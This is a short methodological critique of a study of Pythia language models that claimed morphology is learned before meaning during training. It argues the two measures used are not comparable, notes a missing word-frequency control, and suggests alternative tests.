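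The Pythia models' preference for correct forms began to grow before 100 million training tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. By then the correct form was about 30 times as probable as the incorrect one. To study meaning, the group measured how similar a word's vector during training was to its vector in the finished model. This similarity began to rise only well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. The group concluded that models acquire morphology before meaning.

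The two measures are too different to support this conclusion, because the first tests what the model can do and the second tests when its vectors stop changing. The vectors contain grammatical information as well as meaning, and their similarity to those of the finished model always ends at 1, whatever they contain. The PolyPythias results show that a probe's score can level off long before the directions it uses stop changing, so a similar delay could appear for morphology alone.

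The early preference for correct forms also needs a control for word frequency. If "books." is more common than "book.", a model could prefer it without knowing any grammar. Testing the same two words after "I love this", where only the singular is correct, would reveal this bias. To test meaning, one could measure when the model starts to prefer a sensible word to an absurd one of the same grammatical form, and then compare the curves for grammar and meaning.
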